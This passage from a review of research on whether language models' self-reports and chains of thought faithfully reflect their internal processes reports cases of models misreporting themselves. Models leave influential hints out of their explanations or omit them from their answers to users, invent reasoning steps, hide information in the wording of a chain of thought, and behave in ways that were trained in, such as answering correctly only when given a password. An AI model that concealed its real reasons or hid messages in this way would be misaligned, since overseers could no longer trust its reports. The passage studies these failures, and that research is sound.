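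In some settings, people report what influenced their choices much more accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the same weights from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between the two sets of weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately, which suggests that participants had some information an outsider lacked. Participants were less accurate when reporting how they had combined the features, for instance by looking at only one, than when reporting the weights.

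### Reasons for choices people never made

In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Their 2006 paper, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, reports that participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons for the choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* notes that some of these reasons applied only to the rejected face, so they could not have been reasons for the original choice.

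In a second experiment, with 80 participants, Johansson and colleagues compared the vocabulary of 163 explanations of swapped photographs with that of 228 explanations of real choices. They found very few differences, so a reader could not have told from the wording which reasons people had made up. One participant, for example, explained a choice they had not made by saying that the woman looked kind and resembled a good friend.

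Some participants may have noticed more than they admitted. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a computer with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants' pupils widened after a swap whether or not they mentioned it, and participants often said later that they had noticed swaps without reporting them. Swaps were probably easier to detect than in the original experiment, because there was no card trick and each swapped picture was shown for five seconds. But the results show that a person who doesn't mention something may still know it, and the same could be true of a language model.

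### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers without writing out any steps. For 36 + 59, they found that the model uses two paths at once. One roughly estimates the sum. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

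But when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school, in which 6 + 9 makes 15, so you write down 5, carry the 1 and add it to 3 + 5 to get 9. The description is partly right, since the model does work out that 6 and 9 give a final 5. However, the researchers found a rough estimate in place of the carried 1.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic itself without them. If so, Claude is describing how people add. Someone who had read many arithmetic lessons but knew nothing about Claude would probably have given the same explanation. Claude uses representations of the sum's size and last digit, but it can't report how it combines them. It would have been more accurate for Claude to say that the sum just came to it, as people often say when asked how they remembered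 their mother's maiden name.

Other language models do not seem to carry the 1 either, although researchers disagree about what they do instead. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour certain answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns and slightly raise the scores of other sets of answers, and 158 ends up with the highest score. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and late layers were enough for the model to do arithmetic well, and 91 per cent of these matched a rule that the researchers could recognise.

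Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue instead for a single algorithm. They found that three models represent a number $a$ by its size together with its position on several dials. For a dial with $T$ steps, the representation is built from

$$\left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right]$$

which traces a helix as $a$ increases. The dials have 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. To add two numbers, the model turns each dial by the second number. On the ten-step dial, 36 points to 6, and turning it another 59 steps brings it to 5, the last digit of 95. On the hundred-step dial, the same operation gives 95 directly. When the researchers replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with the values this formula predicts, they got about 86 per cent of the effect of inserting the real activations. The formula worked less well for some other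 tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models don't fully explain the disagreement. The accounts may partly describe the same thing, because a neuron that responds to the ten-step dial could look like one that implements a rule about last digits. Under either account, a model's explanation that it had carried the 1 would be wrong.

Claude's explanation would be more accurate if it had written out the school method before answering, because the carried 1 would then be in the text. Šekrst and Geld draw on a similar distinction from the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who separated reports of what people attended to during a task from explanations that require further inference. A chain of thought might work like the first kind of report if the model uses what it writes.

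### Counting unmentioned hints

One way to check a chain of thought is to put a hint in a question and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, adding misleading hints to prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

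Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the design to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered without a hint. It then answered again with a hint that favoured a particular wrong answer, for example a claim that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. The hint counted as influential only if the model gave a different answer from before and the new answer was the one the hint favoured. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The measure is

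$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and the hint moves 40 of its answers to C. If the chain of thought acknowledges the hint for 28 of those 40, the rate is 28/40, or 70 per cent. The other 160 answers don't count towards the rate. In the experiment, the models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, which is also about 70 per cent. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

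Young also used a second method, which searched the text for telltale words, then passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table gives the percentage of hints acknowledged, as measured by each method.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Single judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
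| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap is probably large for the professor hint because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. A model may write that a professor favours C, say it will check for itself, and then argue for C. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the argument depended on the professor's opinion may not.

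The rates also depend on how the researcher words the hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, almost twice its 2025 score. Young attributes the difference mainly to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general.

Some answers may also have changed by accident. A model that is unsure may switch answers after any change to the prompt, and sometimes the new answer will be the one the hint favours. The experiment would then count the model as failing to mention an influence that never existed. This matters most for hints that changed few answers, such as the one about the model's earlier answer. A sixth hint, which only moved the favoured answer to first place, changed 186 answers, which gives a rough idea of how many changes could be accidental.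 If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row were accidents, and the model mentioned the hint in none of them, excluding them would raise the rate of mentioning the hint from 35.5 to about 50 per cent, which would still be the lowest in the table.

Even with this weakness, the design has an advantage over experiments on people. A researcher can ask a model the same question with and without a hint, with no memory carried over between attempts, and so estimate the hint's effect on a single answer. Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate how many people a cue had affected within a group.

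Readers who see only a model's final answer learn much less about the hints. In a rougher keyword count, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 per cent of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their answers to the user. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though the answers may also omit the hint simply because they are short. In either case, the model clearly had the information and left it out of its answer.

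### Leaving out a cause and inventing one

An explanation can leave out a cause and still be true. Someone who says they took an umbrella because of the forecast isn't lying if they leave out that it was by the door. Similarly, a chain of thought that supports C without mentioning the professor might contain only true statements about the subject of the question.

This defence is weaker in the hint experiments than it first appears. The same model chose a different answer without the hint, so the facts in the question were not enough to lead it to C. If it then presents its argument as the whole basis for C, it misleads the reader even if every sentence is true. Since C was always a wrong answer, the argument will usually contain a mistake as well. But the measure counts only whether a model acknowledged the hint, so a low rate doesn't show that the model invented its reasons.

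Looking inside a model can provide evidence that it invented its stated reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64, that matched its written reasoning. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it cannot easily do, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they suggested an answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer to choose its intermediate steps, so the written steps gave the wrong order of events. These are only a few examples, and the researchers' tools could have missed a calculation.

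Another objection is that hints about professors and stolen answer keys are artificial. Results may also depend heavily on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Models may be more likely to comment on a hint that looks suspicious than on one that looks like ordinary information. A professor's opinion is also reasonable evidence about a hard question, so following it is not necessarily bad reasoning.

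Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, so it also occurs outside the laboratory. However, the percentages from hint experiments do not measure how common it is in ordinary use. Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can help people detect bad behaviour even if it does not exactly match the model's internal computation.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

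In hint experiments, researchers look for an influence on the answer that the model's written reasoning leaves out. They can also test whether the answer depends on the reasoning the model does write. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them, and found that the effect on Claude models' answers varied greatly from task to task.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran a similar test on 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. They call a sentence necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer from that sentence alone. Their score multiplies the share of necessary sentences, $N$, by the share of sentences that are not sufficient:

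$$\text{score} = N \times (1 - S)$$

One task was to classify reviews as positive or negative. For GPT-5.4, deleting a sentence changed the answer 0.1 per cent of the time, and a single sentence was sufficient 98.2 per cent of the time, so its score was almost zero. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 88.3 and 1.6 per cent, for a score of 0.883 × 0.984 = 0.869. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini reasons through the steps it writes, while GPT-5.4 does not use its steps to reach its answer.

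The figures for o4-mini are suspicious. With only two possible answers, random guesses should have matched the original answer about half the time. The model's answers matched in only 1.6 per cent of cases, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. If so, its high score partly reflects how it responds to a damaged prompt. The same problem affects Kimi-K2.5, which was right about only 3 per cent of the reviews when it had to answer without reasoning. A score so far below chance is hard to explain by the model's need for reasoning, the explanation Basu and Chakraborty settled on after trying several wordings of the request.

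They also argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes a model's answer depend on its reasoning steps. But they class GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 as general-purpose models, whereas Young lists both as trained with reinforcement learning. For GPT-OSS-120B, deleting a sentence changed the verdict on a review only 0.3 per cent of the time.

Comparisons between tasks for the same model are more informative. For two versions of DeepSeek-R1, deleting a sentence of the written reasoning changed 36 to 40 per cent of answers about reviews and 91 to 93 per cent of answers to mathematics problems. For Claude Opus, it changed 3 per cent of answers when an artificial review contained a single clue, and 35 per cent when the review mixed praise and criticism. Written steps seem to matter more when the answer isn't obvious from the question. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to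 justify why each step was necessary, it wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but deleting one affected the answer hardly any more than before.

As with activations, deleting a step that matters may not change the answer, because a later sentence may repeat it or the model may work it out again from the question. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2 per cent of mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning and 96 per cent when it could, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only about 1 per cent of the time. The 2 per cent figure may be too low for the reason already given, but the model could well need the text as a whole without needing any particular sentence.

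Deletion also cannot show which internal concepts lie behind an answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models answer questions both directly and after writing a chain of thought. They found the internal features that were active in both cases when the model was about to answer, then deleted these features from the direct run and measured

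$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer after deletion})$$

Deleting the shared features lowered the answer's probability much more than deleting the same number of random features that were active in only one of the two runs. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the drop, and some shared features that influenced the answer represented concepts the written reasoning never mentioned. The shared features may also include a representation of the answer itself, so a large drop doesn't show that the written steps described how the model reached the answer.

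### When written steps carry the calculation

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may need to write down intermediate results that it can't hold in its activations, much as a person uses paper for long multiplication. The written steps are then part of the process that produces the answer. This is a good reason to expect chains of thought to be more faithful on hard problems than on the multiple-choice questions in hint experiments, many of which a model could answer without writing anything down.

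The most convincing test would be to change a partial product in the model's written working and see whether the final total changes by the right amount. This is stricter than checking whether deleting the partial product changes the total at all. However, the model may correct the error, so an unchanged total would not prove that it hadn't used the written working.

A model may need its written steps to do a calculation, but those steps can still leave out why the model chose them. If the model works backwards from a suggested answer, its final line may depend on every step before it, even though the suggestion determined those steps. Young also mentions work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide information in the wording of a chain of thought, where a human reader would not find it, so an answer can depend on something other than what the text appears to say.

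### Reports that change with the wording

Models also report their present state, such as being uncertain or stuck. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports stay the same when the task does. Four models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason. The models were not told the task was impossible. With every action, they had to rate their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

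The models could use a second tool, described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state. The tool did nothing except return a message that the reset was complete. After the models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. After they used a neutral tool that only checked the system's status, their ratings fell by 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model. None of the 200 runs succeeded, so the lower ratings did not reflect any progress.

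Part of the fall may have occurred because models used the reset tool when their ratings were at a peak and likely to fall anyway, since its description invited them to use it when they noticed strain. The neutral tool's description contained no such invitation, so it is an imperfect comparison. In a further condition, the soothing language appeared only in the reset tool's reply, and ratings still fell by 0.90 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.61 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These falls are harder to explain by when the models chose to use the tool.

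Szeider gives two interpretations. The models may have written what fits a story about relief, without any relevant change in their internal state. Or the description may have changed that state, as a patient may feel less pain after taking a sugar pill. In that case the models reported their state faithfully, but the report is still poor evidence of how the task is going.

In another version of the experiment, the instructions told the models to base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding, and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Claude Opus 4.5 then stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Grok 4's ratings still fell by more than a point. Those ratings were wrong under either interpretation, because every submission had failed.

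Behaviour alone cannot show which of the two interpretations of the original ratings is correct. To decide, researchers would need to know the model's internal state independently of its report, for example because they had trained a preference into the model or altered its activations themselves.

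## Self-reports checked against preferences put in by training

An experimenter can know how a model decides, without relying on its reports, by choosing the rule it learns. The experimenter trains the model on many decisions that follow the rule but never shows it a description of the rule. Once the model also follows the rule in new cases, the experimenter asks it how it decides and compares the answer with the rule.

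### Weights that only the choices reveal

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used this design with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The models made choices on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom was choosing a different kind of thing. Macbeth was shopping for a condo, for example, and other characters were choosing loans or holidays. The two options in each choice differed in five attributes. For each character, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character always preferred the option with the higher score,

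$$U = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of an attribute and $x_i$ is its value on a standard scale.

Suppose there are only three attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and Macbeth's weights are +80 for natural light, −60 for ceiling height and +20 for quiet.

| Condo | Light | Ceiling height | Quiet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 72 − 48 + 6 = 30 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 40 − 6 + 12 = 46 |

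Macbeth takes condo B, although most people would probably prefer the brighter one with the higher ceiling. Anyone who saw only this choice could not tell whether he dislikes high ceilings or cares a great deal about quiet. Further choices can separate the two. If he also takes the lower ceiling when the condos are equally bright and quiet, he must dislike high ceilings. Logistic regression does this for all the attributes at once, by finding the weights $\beta_i$ that best fit the choices in

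$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \beta_i (a_i - b_i)}}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the attribute values of the two options.

Plunkett and colleagues trained each model on 50 choices per character, then used 50 new choices per character to estimate how heavily it weighted each attribute. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, where the models could not see any earlier choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's reports therefore account for about 29 per cent of the variation in its estimated weights, and many individual reports were far from the estimates.

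Guessing cannot explain even this moderate accuracy. A model that relied on common sense would report that Macbeth likes high ceilings, and because the preference weights were random, it would be wrong about half the time. When the researchers asked the original models the same questions before this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on whatever preferences they already had, the correlation also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

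The improvement for new characters is encouraging because nobody had put those preferences in. But the weights were no longer random, so common sense could again have helped the models report them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that most of the open models they tested could report such existing preferences better than chance without special training. They suggest that common sense shapes both the choices and the reports. The extra training may have made the models better at expressing common sense as numbers. Researchers could check this by training a second model on the same reports and seeing whether it describes the first model's preferences equally well.

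### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already made this kind of comparison for a simpler self-report. They asked a model to predict a property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as its second letter, without giving the answer first. If the model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u".

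In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B was trained to predict its own answers, and GPT-4o was trained to predict Llama's answers from the same data. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted them correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on its own answers and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o's. More training examples did not close the gap.

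Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples of predictions. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. If the model had only memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions should have favoured the old answers.

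The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself by working out its answer internally and then picking out the second letter. This would explain why the models did badly at predicting properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It also limits what we can learn about reasons from the result, because a model could predict "u" in this way without any information about why it would choose Fuji. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5 per cent of the time.

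A model might also predict itself better than another model can merely because the two models differ. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for how similar the models' internal predictions were. In their tests of judgements about language, similarity explained most of the advantage models had in predicting themselves.

Self-simulation is a less likely explanation of the reports about weights. Simulating one choice, such as which condo Macbeth would take, reveals little about any single weight. To report the weights this way, the model would have to simulate many choices and do something like a regression on them before it began to answer.

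### Recalling a fact without observing the decision

A more serious rival explanation is that training separately changed how the model chooses for Macbeth and stored the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. When asked about the weights, the model would retrieve this fact, much as people give their blood group from memory. The report would then be correct without depending on the process that makes the choice.

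Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing, because the training affects the report without going through the state the report describes. They include Plunkett's own experiment among those that do not rule it out. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call that experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but agree that it does not rule out bypassing. Whether a report comes from a stored fact or from the state itself matters because training cannot store a fact for every situation a model will meet, and a stored fact may become false when the model's behaviour changes.

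The problem is easiest to see with broad tendencies. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer gambles to smaller but certain rewards, to write insecure code, or to manipulate a person into saying a particular word. The training examples never described these tendencies, but afterwards the models often could, for example by answering "risk" when asked whether they preferred risk or safety. Betley and colleagues acknowledged that the training data might have produced the tendency and the description separately.

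Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments and produced the self-descriptions without retraining the model, by adding one fixed direction to its activations. Every answer described the tendency correctly with the direction for risk, and 87 per cent did with the direction for insecure code, compared with 85 per cent for a trained model. Adding the same direction throughout could make the model favour both the gamble and the word "risk", so it could describe itself correctly without using information about how it chooses. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that such self-descriptions get worse when the behaviour appears only after a trigger, which fits this explanation because a direction that is always added cannot represent a tendency that comes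 and goes.

One constant push could not account for the 500 separate weights in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, but the models may have stored many separate facts. This is fairly plausible because every training example began with an instruction to imagine being a particular character, such as Macbeth. The model may have learned his tastes the way it learns other facts about him.

Training a model on correct reports does not necessarily make its reports depend on what they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a certain neuron was. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers set the neuron to a different value, the reports often did not reflect the new value, especially for neurons in late layers.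 The models had learned to rely on other signals that normally accompany the neuron's activity. Reports reflected the changes much better after the researchers included altered values in the training, but this improvement did not extend to neurons left out of the training. The rise from 0.54 to 0.74 in GPT-4o's reports is therefore not evidence that they came to depend more on how it chooses.

### Explanations that follow changed behaviour

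If a model's explanations come from stored facts, they should go out of date when its behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this with Qwen3-8B. They gave the model multiple-choice questions that contained a hint and asked how its answer would change without the hint. They trained it on correct explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changes in the behaviour itself.

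The behaviour changed somewhat anyway. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, and the model now answers B in both cases. It learned in training to explain that removing the hint would change its answer from A to B, but the correct explanation is now that its answer would stay B. When the learned and correct explanations differed, the model gave the correct one 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for moral judgements that could depend on whether a story was in the first or third person, and 63 per cent for refusals that could depend on the user's stated role.

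The researchers replaced all the training explanations with ones that described a Llama model. These matched Qwen's original explanations only 53 per cent of the time. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88 to 69 per cent, but they still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions without explaining how a hint would affect those answers. The model then correctly explained the hint's effect for 90.5 per cent of the questions.

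A model that merely recalled its training explanations probably could not do this. It could still use self-simulation, because the request for an explanation includes the original question. The model could work out its answer with and without the hint, then compare the two. Its explanation would then depend on the process that produces its answers, but we would learn from it only that the hint affects the answer, not how the model uses the hint.

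Guo and colleagues also transplanted the model's activations between pairs of questions at many positions and measured how much each transplant changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the answer and the explanation depend on much of the same information.

The effect depends on how the training is set up. Without the penalty on changes in behaviour, the model's explanations matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour, and the correlation between the effects of the transplants was only 0.53. Guo and colleagues propose that explanations follow behaviour if the training explanations remain true of the model most of the time, with a threshold of about 70 per cent in one experiment. But they found evidence against this when they varied the learning rate, so the conditions for the effect are still unclear.

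### A shared cause for choice and report

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on characters' preferences with Qwen3 models. In the largest, with 32 billion parameters, reports became accurate much later in training than choices did. At an early stage, the intended weights already had a correlation of 0.82 with the weights recovered from the model's choices, but the recovered weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with its reports. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on reports.

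The smaller models learned to choose about equally well but did not learn to report their new preferences. Two of them tended to report the opposite of their actual preferences, which the researchers could not explain.

To find out what had changed in the large model, the researchers removed the effects of the training from one group of layers after another. At the later stage, the information about preferences was about five or six layers earlier than at the earlier stage. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if the information is available before the layers that put it into words. To test this, they took the model with 14 billion parameters, which normally reported badly, and restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate, so the location of the information probably affects whether a model can report it.

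They then tested whether choices and reports have a shared cause. If training had stored a separate fact for use in reports, the two should depend on different parts of what the model learned. The researchers built 32 pairs of models and trained both members of each pair on the choices of the same new character. One started from the early stage of the large model and reported badly, while the other started from the later stage and reported well. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the new training contributed to choices and how much it contributed to reports. They compared the two lists of contributions, $c$ and $r$, by their cosine similarity,

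$$\text{similarity} = \frac{c \cdot r}{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the lists have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

These contributions are only estimates, so the researchers also ran a direct test. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the training's effect on the other task returned. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

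Accurate reports therefore tend to share more of their causes with the choices they describe. But an average similarity of 0.34 is far from a full match, and the two groups' scores overlapped, so the test cannot show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but does not come from the process it describes.

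A model's choices and its reports of its preferences can share a cause without the model observing itself choosing. The model may store Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings once and use it both to choose and to report. It would then be recalling a stored preference when it reports, but changing that preference would change its choices as well as its reports. The model would know the preference and be able to report it, but that would not include knowing how it combines its preferences to reach a decision.

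### Training models to match their descriptions

Some researchers want to train models to describe themselves accurately. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. It then trains a single small add-on to make every copy describe its own behaviour. The researchers tested it on copies left out of its training, so it could not have memorised descriptions of them. However, it might detect traces of how those copies were trained instead of the process behind their behaviour.

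Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, make a broader proposal. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. They would also score whether a model's description of its behaviour agrees with what it does. In one version, training maximises

$$L + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where $L$ is the usual measure of performance, $\phi$ is 0 when the description and the behaviour agree and −1 when they do not, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts.

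Training can make a model's self-reports agree with its behaviour by changing either one. If a medical model follows a patient's suggested diagnosis but reports that it considers only symptoms, training could make it report the suggestion's influence or make it ignore the suggestion. Belinda Li argues in *Introspective Interpretability* for doing both, partly because a model whose behaviour has to fit a short description should be easier to predict. Changing the behaviour to fit the description partly resembles Anscombe's practical knowledge, which the facts are supposed to fit. But here the training procedure brings the two into line, rather than the model's own understanding of what it is doing.

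Li also warns that training a model to explain itself may change its behaviour and make the training explanations false. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that some change is tolerable, so developers may not need to replace the explanations constantly.

A model can also easily achieve perfect agreement in useless ways, such as by answering A to every question and reporting that hints never affect it. Pres and colleagues therefore suggest combining the new score with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. They accept that enforcing consistency could make a model worse at tasks that need flexibility, but think some loss of accuracy may be worth it where people need to check a model's decisions.

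The score depends only on whether the report matches the preference, so a model could also score well by recalling stored facts about itself. The neuron experiments suggest that researchers could address this by altering the decision process during training and rewarding the model only when its report changes accordingly. This is straightforward for one neuron, but a preference may be spread over many layers, so researchers would first have to find out what to alter.

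## Self-reports checked against internal states

Experimenters can also set an internal state directly by adding a known pattern to a model's activations at a single layer. They can then ask the model about its internal state and compare the answer with what they added. The pattern is present only while the model processes that prompt, so the model cannot have stored a fact about it during training, as it may have with trained-in preferences.

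### Adding a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models with this method, called concept injection. To find a pattern for bread, for example, Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. Subtracting the average activations for many other words left what was specific to bread. Lindsey then added this pattern while the model worked on a different prompt:

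$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h})$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations without the injection, $\bar{h}$ is the average for other words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection.

In the new prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because an injection tends to make a model write about the concept, and a model that had already started writing about bread could infer the injection from its own words. In one successful trial, Lindsey injected a pattern derived from text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

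Lindsey set four criteria for an introspective report. It must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must be internal and not run through the model's earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before or while reporting it. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer, and then write "love" because that is now the most probable word. The answer would be accurate but fail the last criterion, because the model would have had no information about its own state until it finished the sentence.

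A tendency to write "love" does not by itself make a model answer yes when asked whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey therefore treats correct detections as evidence that the model represents its own state, but acknowledges that this evidence is indirect.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective strength and layer (about two thirds of the way through the network). The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without injection. A true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent could produce that result, but even that is far below 20 per cent. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It detected random patterns only when they were much stronger, and even then in just 9 of 100 trials.

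To test whether injections simply make a model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no. The number of yes answers did not rise. An injection might also push the model towards mentioning the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought about it might be the easiest way to do so. When another version of the prompt let the model write about any concept it chose if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of injections.

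The result depends heavily on how the researcher asks. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised what had happened. The result also depends on training, since models trained only to predict text gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

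### Whether the model meant to say it

Users can write part of Claude's reply, and the model then continues as if it had written those words. Lindsey used this to test whether a model can tell which words it intended. The model read a sentence and was asked what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

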